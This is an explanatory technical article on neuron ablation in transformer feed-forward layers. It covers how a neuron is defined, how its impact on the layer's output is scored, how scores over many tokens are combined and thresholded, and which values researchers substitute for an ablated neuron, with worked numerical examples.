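# Measuring the effect of ablating individual neurons in transformer feed-forward layers

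## What a feed-forward neuron is and what removing one means

Researchers use ablation to find out what one part of a neural network contributes. They switch the part off, run the network again, and measure what changes. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, the part is often a single neuron, one of the thousands of intermediate numbers that each feed-forward layer computes for every piece of text it processes. There are many ways to ablate a neuron, partly because researchers disagree about what one neuron is.

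### Where the layer sits

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of d numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP or FFN), which processes each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the position's vector, which is therefore a running sum, called the residual stream. The model uses the final value of this sum to compute a logit, or raw score, for each token in its vocabulary as the possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities. The loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, averaged over positions, so a higher loss means worse predictions.

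The feed-forward layer of the original transformer has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

y = φ(xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2

Here x is the layer's input at one position, a row of d numbers. The first matrix expands it to m numbers, φ transforms each one separately, and the second matrix maps the result back to d numbers. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives m = 4d as the typical size and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, as φ. GPT-2 and many models of its generation use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that can output slightly negative values.

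Most newer models have a gated layer instead. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) replaced the first half of the layer with the product of two separate projections of x. In the version known as SwiGLU,

y = (SiLU(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up)W_down

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and SiLU(z) is z times the sigmoid of z. There are no biases. The third matrix costs parameters, so the 2020 comparison cut m by a third to keep the total the same. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models commonly use this form, according to Cherilyn and Safaai (2026), in *Supernodes and Halos*.

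### The layer as a sum

The two layers differ only in how they produce the m intermediate numbers. Write u for that vector, just before the last matrix, and v_k for row k of the last matrix. A vector times a matrix is a weighted sum of the matrix's rows, so in both cases

y = u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + … + u_m v_m + b

with b the output bias, if the layer has one. Neuron k is coordinate k of u. Its activation u_k changes from token to token, while its write vector v_k stays fixed once training ends. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same decomposition under other names: the write vector is a "subvalue", and the input weights that determine its coefficient are a "subkey".

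Setting the activation u_k to zero removes one term from the sum and leaves the others unchanged. Because the layer's output is linear in u, though not in x, it changes by exactly −u_k v_k. If the activation is 2 at one token and −0.1 at the next, ablation subtracts 2v_k at the first and adds 0.1v_k at the second. Ablating one neuron can therefore change the layer's output only along the line of its write vector, v_k. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) writes the change over a whole passage as the outer product of the neuron's column of activations and its write vector.

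A neuron's contribution is also only one term among many. Llama-3.1-8B has d = 4,096 and 14,336 neurons per layer, or about 459,000 across its 32 layers. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model studied in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) has 8,960 per layer and 250,880 in total.

### Which edits remove the same neuron

A researcher can zero an activation while the model runs, or edit the weights beforehand. In a gated layer without biases, the activation is u_k = SiLU(x·g_k) × (x·p_k), where g_k is column k of the gate matrix and p_k is column k of the up matrix. Three different weight edits then do the same job:

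- Zero the up column. The second factor becomes zero for every input, and u_k with it.
- Zero the gate column. The first factor becomes SiLU(0), which is zero.
- Zero row k of the output matrix. The activation survives, but it now multiplies a vector of zeros.

(Papers that write x as a column swap the words "row" and "column" throughout. Nothing else changes.)

The gate edit works only because SiLU is zero at zero. The older GLU layer uses a sigmoid gate, which equals one half at zero, so the same edit would leave the neuron acting as a linear unit at half strength.

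In a plain layer with an input bias, zeroing a neuron's input column is not equivalent to zeroing its output row. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives the standard formula, with the bias inside the nonlinearity: u_k = GELU(x·w_k + b_k). Zeroing the input column w_k leaves an activation of GELU(b_k). With b_k = 1 that is about 0.84, so the neuron still adds 0.84v_k at every position, regardless of the text. Removing the neuron requires either zeroing the bias entry as well or zeroing the output row v_k.

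This matters because several papers define a neuron as a piece of a weight matrix. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, call any single row or column a neuron, and so do Chen and colleagues. *SafeNexus* (2026) uses a row of the up or the gate projection. Under the row-or-column definition, one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 43,008 feed-forward "neurons" but only 14,336 different ablations. In both multilingual papers, the researchers recognize this overlap but keep the definition. Zhao and colleagues observe that deactivating the kth neuron of the output matrix is equivalent to deactivating the kth neuron of the up matrix, and they score both with one formula. Chen and colleagues derive the equivalence in an appendix.

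How a study counts neurons mainly affects the percentages it reports. Zhao and colleagues found that deactivating about 0.13% of all neurons destroyed two models' ability to summarise text in four languages, while deactivating the same number of random neurons had no noticeable effect. Their total counts some hidden units more than once and includes rows and columns of the attention matrices, so the figure isn't comparable to 0.13% of hidden units. The difference between the targeted and random ablations probably still holds. Duplicates have the same score, so targeted selection tends to pick both, while a random draw seldom does. The random control may well have removed more distinct feed-forward units than the targeted ablation did.

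"Neuron" can also mean one of the d coordinates at the layer's interface with the residual stream. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of analysis, uses this meaning for MLP neurons by default. Its other setting uses the m hidden units, which its documentation describes as what most interpretability work means by the term. For Llama-3.1-8B, the default gives 4,096 neurons per layer and the other setting gives 14,336. The two are also different kinds of object, because zeroing an output coordinate removes one component of every hidden unit's contribution to the layer's output.

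### Why these coordinates and not others

Any vector can be described in infinitely many coordinate systems, but the nonlinearity acts separately on each of the original coordinates. This is why we ablate coordinate k of u rather than some mixture of neurons 5 and 9. For example, ReLU turns the intermediate values (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate the pair counterclockwise by 45 degrees, apply ReLU, and rotate back, we get (1, −1) instead. Rotating the hidden vector therefore changes what the layer computes, so the original axes are part of the layer's definition. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a coordinate system a privileged basis, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The term means that the architecture encourages features to align with the axes, but does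 not guarantee that they will.

Reordering a layer's neurons along with their weights doesn't change what the layer computes, so a neuron's number is only a label. In a plain layer with GELU, reordering is the only such change, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* explains. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes another for gated layers. You can multiply an up column by any nonzero number and divide the matching output row by the same number without changing the layer's output. For example, an activation can become ten times larger while its write vector becomes ten times shorter. So in a gated layer, neither the size of u_k nor the length of v_k means much alone. Ablation subtracts their product, which is meaningful because rescaling doesn't change it.

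The layer's output has no such preferred axes, at least in theory. *ARO* (2026) describes how rotating the residual stream leaves the model's function unchanged if the same rotation is built into every matrix that takes input from the stream or adds to it. However, models rescale the residual vector before each layer, with a learned gain for each coordinate. Sweeney (2026) adds, in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, that full rotations are exact only after those gains are folded into the neighbouring weights. If the gains are left in place, the changes that preserve the function are reorderings of the coordinates and, in models that rescale with RMSNorm, sign flips. All of these changes can alter the value of a given output coordinate, but they leave each neuron's activation the same.

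Arora and colleagues found that the distinction matters in practice. Using short sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject, they searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units that could preserve the correct choice of verb when all other units were held at their average values. Sets of hidden activations could be about 100 times smaller than sets of output coordinates. The researchers hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference, but their experiment does not isolate the cause.

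The transformer architecture gives the residual stream no preferred axes, but this is only roughly true of trained models. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* starts from the finding that residual coordinates are special in practice, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models by matching single coordinates across models, then repeating the match after a random rotation. The average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 pairs they compared.

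### Where the method came from

Neuroscientists have long damaged small areas of animals' brains to see which abilities are lost. The computer scientist Allen Newell borrowed their word for this, "ablation", for AI systems in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Researchers have removed single units from neural networks and measured the effect since at least the late 1980s, when they wanted to prune networks, or shrink them by deleting unneeded parts. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Most ablation effects in the current literature are calculated as some version of this difference.

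They also explained why large outgoing weights are not a reliable sign that a unit matters. The effects of those weights may cancel, and the receiving units may already be saturated or have weak connections onward. A constant could also replace any unit whose activity hardly varies. In their smallest example, only the first of a network's four inputs was needed. Training still gave the first three inputs weights of 3.15, 1.23 and 0.83, which tracked how strongly each input correlated with the answer. Removing the first input raised the error by 5.36, while removing the third raised it by only 0.06.

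Scoring every unit this way takes a full pass through the data for each one. Mozer and Smolensky found that this took too much computation even for their networks, which were tiny by present standards, so they approximated the scores using derivatives. The Qwen model above would require 250,880 passes.

### What a measurement has to fix

A report that ablating a neuron raised the loss by some amount leaves several things unspecified, including the unit ablated. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that are more active on story-like text and ablated all 4,157 of them together, about 0.9% of the model's neurons. Testing each one separately would have taken too much compute, and they state that their causal claims apply to the set.

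Removing a neuron also means choosing a value to replace its activation. Zero is the simplest choice, but many researchers prefer the neuron's average activation. Researchers also choose which token positions to remove the neuron from. Editing the weights removes it at every position, whereas intervening while the model runs can remove it at only one. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two positions as two different units.

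The choice of readout, the quantity in which the researcher looks for a change, can by itself determine the result. The readout might be the layer's own output, the logits, the loss or the score on a task. If it is the loss, the researcher must also specify which tokens it covers. Mishra tested models that write out their reasoning before answering and found that the loss on the final answer was nearly zero, between 0.00009 and 0.0036, because the reasoning had already stated the answer. This leaves almost nothing to measure in a score based on those tokens. Mozer and Smolensky found a related problem in a network where one hidden unit handled a rule covering 15 of 16 cases and another handled the single exception. Measured by absolute error, the estimated relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error, the order reversed, to 0.029 and 0.033, because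 squaring makes the errors on cases the network has learned well almost negligible.

Finally, which neurons rank as most important depends heavily on the text used to measure them. Cherilyn and Safaai ranked the neurons in each layer by an estimate of how much their removal would raise the loss, using calibration text from WikiText-2, the web corpus C4, computer code and arXiv papers. In every case a small group dominated, but the top 1% changed with the source. The neurons shared by the top 1% groups from two different sources made up only about 6% of the two groups combined.

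## The size of the change in the layer's output

Zeroing neuron k at one token position changes the layer's output by −u_k v_k. This change is a vector with thousands of coordinates, but ranking neurons requires one number per neuron. Researchers usually use the vector's norm, or length, as the impact score. They can compute this score for every neuron from one run of the unmodified model, whereas measuring how each ablation changes the model's predictions takes a separate run per neuron.

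### Deriving the score

The norm of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Multiplying a vector by a number multiplies its norm by the number's absolute value, so the impact score at one position is |u_k| × ‖v_k‖.

Over a text of l tokens, the layer's activations form a table with l rows and m columns. Column k, written a_k, holds neuron k's activation at every position. Zeroing the neuron subtracts a_k[t] × v_k from row t of the output. The whole change is therefore a table whose entry at token t and coordinate j is a_k[t] × v_k[j], up to sign. This is the outer product that Chen and colleagues derive. To find its norm, we square every entry and add:

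Σ_t Σ_j a_k[t]² v_k[j]² = (Σ_t a_k[t]²) × (Σ_j v_k[j]²)

The double sum splits in two because each entry is a number that depends only on the token times a number that depends only on the coordinate. Taking the square root gives

impact(k) = ‖a_k‖ × ‖v_k‖

The impact is exactly the norm of the neuron's activations times the norm of its write vector, for any text and any activation function. For example, if a neuron's activations at two tokens are 2 and −0.1 and its write vector is (0.4, −0.3), the activations have norm √4.01, or about 2.002, and the write vector has norm 0.5. The impact is about 1.001, and nearly all of it comes from the first token.

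(The "L2 norm" of a matrix can mean either the root of the summed squares or the largest singular value. An outer product has only one nonzero singular value, so for a single neuron the two agree. For two or more neurons removed together they can differ.)

Zhao and colleagues define impact slightly later in the computation, as the change in the residual stream after the whole transformer block. For a feed-forward neuron, this usually equals the change in the feed-forward layer's output, because the block adds that output to a residual stream that is the same with and without the neuron. This still holds when the layer's input is normalised. As *Perturbation Probing* (2026) explains, ablating a neuron doesn't change the layer's input, so every other neuron in the layer keeps its activation.

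### Three ways to compute the same number

The most direct method is to zero one neuron, recompute the layer's output, take the norm of the change, then restore the neuron and repeat for the next one. Even with saved activations, this means repeating the last matrix multiplication for every neuron. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, that step takes about 59 million multiplications per token, or about 840 billion for all 14,336 neurons.

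Zhao and colleagues replace the loop with a set of masks, a method they call parallel neuron detection. The mask for neuron k is a vector with a one in place k and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying the activations by it, entry by entry, leaves only u_k. The m masked activation vectors, stacked as rows, form a diagonal matrix. Multiplying this matrix by the output matrix gives a matrix whose row k is u_k v_k, and the norm of that row is neuron k's impact.

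In their formula, the masking step is written as a product of the activation vector and the mask matrix. The mask matrix is a diagonal matrix of ones, which is the identity, so an ordinary matrix product would leave the activations unchanged. The step must instead be an entry-by-entry product of the mask matrix with m copies of the activations, one per mask.

How much this saves depends on the implementation. If the program builds the m × m table of masked activations and multiplies it in full by the output matrix, it does the same 840 billion multiplications as the loop, but in a single call that suits the hardware. The table has 206 million entries per token, almost all zero. A program that skips the zeros needs only about 59 million multiplications to form the rows. Unless it reduces each row to its norm as it goes, it must still store 59 million numbers per token, or about 117 gigabytes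 for a 1,000-token text at two bytes per number.

The factored form avoids the rows. It uses the norm of each write vector, which only has to be computed once because it never changes, and a running total of each neuron's squared activations as the model processes the text. Squaring the activations adds 14,336 multiplications per token in each layer, and one pass over the text scores all of the model's roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons. The three methods give the same scores, apart from rounding.

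The shortcut applies only to the layer's own output. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) looks for neurons in GPT-2 large that affect the probabilities of chosen words. Kavuri et al. zero one column of the layer's output matrix at a time, pass the layer's result through the model's final normalisation and output matrix, and add up the changes in the words' log-probabilities. Normalisation and the conversion to probabilities are both nonlinear, so this change doesn't split into two factors, and they have to test each neuron separately. They reduce the computation by averaging all their examples into one vector first, but 36 layers of 5,120 neurons still require 184,320 evaluations.

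### A layer with three neurons

Suppose a layer has three neurons and a two-dimensional output, and at some token the activations are u = (2, 0.5, −1).

| Neuron | Activation | Write vector | Norm of write vector | Impact | Output without the neuron | Norm of that output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.5 | 1 | (1.5, 1.0) | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.5 | (3, 4) | 5 | 2.5 | (0.8, −1.6) | 1.79 |
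| 3 | −1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (2.3, 1.4) | 2.69 |

The layer's output is the sum of the three contributions, (0.8, −0.6) + (1.5, 2) + (0, −1) = (2.3, 0.4), with a norm of about 2.33.

Neuron 1 has the largest activation, followed by neuron 3 and then neuron 2. But neuron 2 changes the output most, because its write vector is ten times as long as neuron 1's. Neurons 1 and 3 change the output by the same amount.

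The impacts are not shares of a total, since they add up to 4.5, almost twice the norm of the output. The sum exceeds the norm because the contributions point in different directions and partly cancel. For example, neuron 2 raises the second coordinate by 2, and the other two neurons together lower it by 1.6. Neuron 2's impact alone is larger than the norm of the output.

The score also doesn't show whether removing a neuron makes the output vector shorter or longer. Neurons 1 and 3 both score 1, but removing neuron 1 shortens the vector and removing neuron 3 lengthens it.

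Within a layer, the changes from removing several neurons add exactly as vectors, for the reason given in *Perturbation Probing*, but their norms do not add. Removing neurons 2 and 3 together changes the output by (−1.5, −1), which has a norm of 1.80, less than the 2.5 for removing neuron 2 alone.

### Using one factor without the other

Many papers rank neurons by only one factor of the product, either the activation or the write vector's norm. In a gated layer, each factor depends on the arbitrary scaling of the weights. If we multiply neuron 1's write vector by ten and divide its up weights by ten, its activation becomes 0.2 and its write vector's norm becomes 5, but its impact is still 1. The neuron falls from first to last by activation and rises from last to joint first by write-vector norm.

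Training with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours a scale at which a neuron's up column and write vector are equally long, because the penalty is lowest there. The factors in a trained model may therefore be less arbitrary than the example suggests, but the model's behaviour doesn't determine them.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) show how far the measures can diverge. They trained small ReLU networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. ReLU neurons can be rescaled in a similar way, since multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. To estimate how many neurons contributed, the researchers used a formula that converts a list of sizes, one per neuron, into an effective number of neurons, which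 is 256 if all the sizes are equal and one if only one of them is nonzero.

The norms of the outgoing weights, which correspond to write vectors, suggested that the computation was spread over about 154 neurons. Weighting those norms by each neuron's average absolute activation gave a ratio of 0.34, or about 87 neurons. Removing each neuron in turn and measuring the change in the correct answer's logit gave a ratio of 0.42, or about 108 neurons. The outgoing weights alone therefore made the computation look much more widely spread than it was, while the weighted norms came closer to the measured effects. With a modified training method, the outgoing weights again gave the highest count, at 254 neurons, compared with about 207 for the weighted norms and 205 for removal. These networks are tiny, and two measures can agree on how concentrated the effects are without agreeing on which neurons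 have them.

Activation alone makes more sense when the question is where a neuron is active, rather than how much it contributes. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) converts each neuron's average activation on a text into a z-score by subtracting the neuron's mean over all the texts and dividing by its standard deviation. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten also multiplies its standard deviation by ten, so its z-scores stay the same. But the z-scores can't be used to tell which of two neurons writes more to the residual stream, because every neuron ends up with the same mean and spread.

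*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) uses a score that resembles impact but omits both the write vector and the gate. The method chooses training documents that engage the same neurons as examples of a target task. Like Zhao and colleagues, it zeroes a column of a weight matrix, but it measures the change in that matrix's output instead of the layer's. For the up matrix, the score is then |x·p_k|, the size of one of the two factors in the activation. If x·p_k is 5 and the gate factor is 0.01, the score is 5 while the activation is 0.05. Dividing the up weights by ten and making the write vector ten times longer would leave the model unchanged but cut the score to a tenth. When the scores came from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, data chosen with them raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 4.9 points over random selection. This is evidence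 that the score characterises documents well, but not that it measures what a neuron contributes.

In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) multiply a neuron's average activation by its write vector, take the norm of the product, and divide it by the total for the layer.

One can also divide the impact by the norm of the layer's output or of the residual stream. At a single token, this can't change the ranking within a layer, since every neuron's score has the same divisor, but it can change comparisons between layers. Dividing by the residual norm is useful because later layers normalise the residual stream before they read it, so a change of norm 1 in a stream of norm 10 matters roughly as much as a change of norm 10 in a stream of norm 100. Dividing by the layer's own output norm is less helpful,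 because a layer whose contributions mostly cancel has a small output, which makes every neuron in it look large. In the example, neuron 2's impact would be 107% of the layer's output norm.

### Layers that normalise their output

The formula assumes that the layer's output goes straight into the residual stream. In Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, it goes through another normalisation first. The quantity the layer adds to the stream is

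z = g ⊙ y / rms(y)

where rms(y) is the root mean square of the coordinates of y, and g holds a learned gain for each coordinate. Removing a neuron now changes the divisor as well as y, so it rescales every other neuron's contribution. The change no longer lies along the neuron's write vector, and its norm is no longer |u_k| × ‖v_k‖.

As an extreme case, suppose all of a layer's contributions point in the same direction. Removing one shortens y, but the normalisation restores its length, so z stays the same. The simple formula still gives the removed neuron a positive score.

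The three-neuron layer shows a milder version of this. With gains of one, removing neurons 1, 2 and 3 changes z by 0.58, 1.69 and 0.53 respectively. Removing neuron 2 still causes the largest change, but neurons 1 and 3 are no longer tied. The normalised outputs all have the same length here, so the size of each change depends only on how far the output turns, which is about 24 degrees for neuron 1 and about 21 for neuron 3.

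An exact score is still practical to compute for these models. The norm of the change in z depends only on a few inner products between y and the write vectors, some of them weighted by the squared gains, and we can compute these for all neurons at once with two extra matrix-vector multiplications per token. However, the score no longer splits into one factor for the text and one for the weights, because the divisor is different at every token.

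Chen and colleagues include Gemma2-9B and Gemma3-4B among their 20 models, but their formula does not include normalisation after the feed-forward layer. If they applied the formula as written, the scores for those two models measure the change in y, not the change in what the layer adds to the residual stream.

### Standing in for the model's output

Papers often use the impact score alongside a definition that covers more than the score measures. Chen and colleagues, for example, call a neuron activated if removing it changes the model's final output embedding by at least a threshold σ. Testing every neuron this way would take too much computation, so in an appendix they compute the change in the output of the neuron's own layer, which they call a "proxy or component for the overall impact".

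Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same substitution in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, which looks for neurons that text-only models and vision-language models both use in multi-step problems. Their main text defines these neurons by the final output, but their appendix computes the layer-level change, with the norm squared. Squaring doesn't affect a ranking, but it changes what a threshold means, so a cutoff of 0.01 on the squared norm is a cutoff of 0.1 on the norm. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* is more explicit about the substitution, stating in its main text that measuring the final output takes a lot of computation and that its score is a local approximation.

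In all these papers, a neuron "whose removal significantly changes the output" means one that adds a long vector to its own layer's output, or to part of it. That vector might have little effect on later layers, or they might amplify it. Only a comparison with measured ablation effects can show how often these are also the neurons whose removal significantly changes the model's final output.

### Combining many tokens

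The derivation combined tokens by taking the square root of the sum of squares, because that is the norm of the whole change. Researchers also use the mean or the maximum, and the choice affects which neurons look important. The table below compares three hypothetical neurons, each with a write vector of norm 1, over 100 tokens.

| Activation over 100 tokens | Root of summed squares | Mean of absolute values | Signed mean | Largest absolute value |
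|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at every token | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 at one token, 0 elsewhere | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 and −1 alternately | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The impact score doesn't distinguish between these neurons. Neurons with steady activity rank higher by the mean, while those with rare bursts rank higher by the maximum. A neuron that responds only to one unusual word would rank low by the mean, even if it matters a lot when that word appears.

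In gated layers, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so a signed mean can understate the neuron's effect. Shi and colleagues average the signed activations before taking the norm. A neuron that pushes the output one way on half the inputs and the opposite way on the other half therefore scores near zero, even though removing it would change the layer's output every time. Liu and colleagues also average the activations over a string, but they do so to test whether a neuron is more active on stories than on other text, and a signed average is easier to defend for that comparison.

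Text length also affects the score. If a neuron's activity is steady, the root of the summed squares grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so a 400-token document gives twice the score of a 100-token one. With a fixed threshold, the same neuron can pass on the long document and fail on the short one. Dividing by the square root of the length solves this, but the published formulas of Zhao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues omit this step. Chen and colleagues score neurons on 1,000 sentences in each of six languages, including English, Thai and Swahili. Tokenizers usually split a Thai or Swahili sentence into more pieces than its English equivalent. If one language needs 2.25 times as many tokens as another, its scores are 1.5 times as high for the same level of activity.

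### Choosing which neurons count

Selecting a set of neurons from a ranking requires a cutoff. Zhao and colleagues set a threshold and require a neuron to exceed it on every document in a language. A larger corpus makes this test stricter, because the neuron has to pass on more documents. Their corpora, which they sized to cover most of each language's vocabulary, range from 20,000 texts for Chinese, Spanish and Russian to 180,000 for English. A neuron with a 99.99% chance of passing on any one text, independently of the others, has about a 14% chance of passing on all 20,000 and about one chance in 66 million of passing on all 180,000. Real documents aren't independent, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, with the same threshold, counts of neurons for different languages partly reflect the sizes of the corpora. Chen and colleagues also require a neuron to pass on every text, but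 they use the same number of sentences for each language, which removes this particular imbalance.

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* uses a less strict rule. It lists the highest-scoring neurons in each layer for each document, then weights every neuron by the share of documents that list it. Missing the list for one unusual document therefore lowers a neuron's weight only slightly.

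A single threshold for the whole model again ignores differences in scale. Residual stream vectors usually get longer with depth, and layers that write longer vectors have more neurons above any fixed threshold. Scale also differs between parts of a block. Cui and colleagues use one threshold for feed-forward and attention neurons, and found that the neurons shared by two Qwen models were concentrated in the attention layers' key matrices. A layer has far fewer key columns than hidden units, so each column probably accounts for a larger part of its layer's output. A common threshold would then favour key columns whether or not the concentration is a real property of the models.

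Taking the top K neurons in each layer avoids this, but assumes that every layer has the same number of important neurons. Shi and colleagues take the top 3%, which would be 430 neurons in a layer of 14,336. They also divide each score by the layer's total, but this doesn't change which neurons are selected, because their order within the layer stays the same. They run the selection once on harmful requests and once on harmless ones, and keep the neurons that appear only in the first list. This is meant to isolate neurons specific to safety, but it would also keep a neuron ranked 430th on harmful requests and 431st on harmless ones, even though its behaviour barely differs between the two.

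Rules that demand a high score on every document also favour neurons that are always on. The average squared activation is the square of the mean plus the variance, so a constant activation counts as much as one that varies with the text. A neuron with a constant activation adds the same vector at every position, much as an output bias does. When Sager and colleagues trained their network with AdamW, a variant of the Adam training algorithm, between 20 and 50 neurons became active on every input and added a constant offset to all the logits. Zeroing these neurons had a large measured effect, but replacing them with their average activation changed test accuracy by at most 0.003. They also made the network look far more concentrated than it was. The activation-weighted ratio at the end of training averaged 0.41 with them included, and 0.88 when the researchers left them out and subtracted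 the constant part of every other neuron's activation.

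## What to put in the neuron's place

Replacing neuron k's activation u_k with a number r changes the layer's output by (r − u_k)v_k, a vector of length |u_k − r| × ‖v_k‖. When r = 0, this length is the impact score. Using any other constant is equivalent to deleting the neuron and adding r × v_k to the layer's output bias.

### Six replacements

Researchers mainly use six replacements, which answer different questions.

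| Name | Value put in the neuron's place | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if we delete the neuron's term from the layer's sum? |
| Mean | The neuron's average activation over a dataset | How much does the model depend on the neuron's departures from its average? |
| Resampled | Its activation on a random other input | What happens if the activation belongs to the wrong text? |
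| Counterfactual | Its activation on a matched input that differs in one relevant respect | Does the neuron carry the difference between these two inputs? |
| Peak | Its most common activation in a dataset | What happens if the neuron stays in its usual state? |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss over a dataset | How well could the rest of the model do if the neuron never varied? |

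Zeroing needs no data and has the same effect as pruning the neuron. The usual objection is that zero is arbitrary. Li and Subramani (2026) note in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a model's components. This is less of a problem for a feed-forward neuron than for an attention head, because ReLU, GELU and SiLU often leave neurons at or near zero.

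A neuron's mean activation depends on the dataset. Suppose a neuron's activation is near 0 on ordinary text but always 10 at the last token of an arithmetic prompt. If we replace it with its mean over ordinary text, we remove that signal. If we use its mean at the last token of arithmetic prompts, we replace 10 with 10 and measure no effect, even if the model can't do arithmetic without the neuron. Li and Subramani take the mean over altered versions of the task's prompts, separately for each token position. This removes only the part of the activation that varies between prompts of that kind.

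A counterfactual input is a minimally edited version of the original. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) pair "The keys on the table", which needs "are" next, with "The key on the table", which needs "is". They run the model on both and copy the chosen neurons' activations from one run into the other. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens for the positions to correspond, so they discard pairs that don't. It is also hard to write such pairs for open-ended behaviour like telling a story. (Names vary here. Many papers call this activation patching, and Li and Subramani call it resample ablation.)

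Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) introduced peak ablation in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They sort a neuron's activations into bins of equal width and replace the neuron's activation with the midpoint of the fullest bin. They hypothesise that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that moving it away from this default adds noise to the residual stream.

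Optimal ablation replaces the neuron's activation with a constant chosen to keep the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to those of the intact model. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean activation. It is the same for every input but specific to the task the inputs come from.

### A steady neuron and a rare one

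We can compare most of these replacements without running a model. If a neuron's activations have mean μ and standard deviation σ, replacing them with a constant r moves the activation by an average squared distance of

σ² + (μ − r)²

The first term is the variation that any constant removes. The second is the amount added by choosing a constant other than the mean. Replacing each activation with one from an unrelated token gives 2σ², because the original and the replacement both vary. The table applies this to three hypothetical neurons.

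| Activations | Mean | Zero | Mean ablation | Resampled | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 2, with a standard deviation of 0.1 | 2 | 4.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | About 0.01 |
| 10 at one token in 100, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 1.00 |
| 0 at half the tokens, 4 at the other half | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The steady neuron in the first row works almost like a bias. Zeroing it subtracts about 2v_k at every position, whereas mean ablation keeps that offset and changes the output by only about 0.1v_k. The change from zeroing is about 20 times as large in length and 401 times as large in squared length. If later layers rely on the offset, zeroing can do great damage while mean ablation does almost none, as with the always-active neurons that Sager and colleagues found in their small addition network.

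Whether this neuron is important depends on the question. Someone pruning the model needs to know that deleting the neuron will break it and that adding 2v_k to the output bias will nearly repair it. The mean-ablation result is the relevant one for studying what the neuron contributes to processing a particular sentence, since the offset is the same for every sentence.

For the neuron that rarely fires, zero and mean ablation make nearly the same change. Zero ablation changes the activation at one token in 100, by the full 10. Mean ablation changes it by 9.9 at that token and by 0.1 at each of the other 99. Resampling changes the activation twice as much, and half of that change comes from tokens where the neuron should be inactive. At about one in 100 of those tokens, resampling inserts a 10 from another text, so it adds false signals as well as removing real ones.

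Averaging the loss over many tokens can hide the effect of a neuron that rarely fires, just as averaging can hide the neuron in an activation score. If removing the neuron raises the loss by 2 at the one token where it fires and leaves it unchanged elsewhere, the average loss over 100 tokens rises by only 0.02. Choosing a different replacement value does not fix this problem.

For the neuron in the last row, mean ablation changes the activation less than zeroing does, but it sets it to a value that the neuron never takes and that later layers have never received. Zeroing puts the neuron in one of its two normal states.

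### Missing information and misleading information

The damage depends on the signal a replacement carries as well as its distance from the original activation. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. The first is deletion, in which later layers no longer receive the information the original activation held about the input. The second, which they call spoofing, gives later layers wrong information. The replacement may cause the model to treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with what the rest of the network has computed and produce internal states that never arose in training.

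One test case is a prompt in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone. GPT-2 small completes it with "John". If we blank out a component that helps to find the right name, we delete information. If we instead give it the value it had on a sentence about two other people, we delete the same information and also insert evidence for a name that isn't in the prompt.

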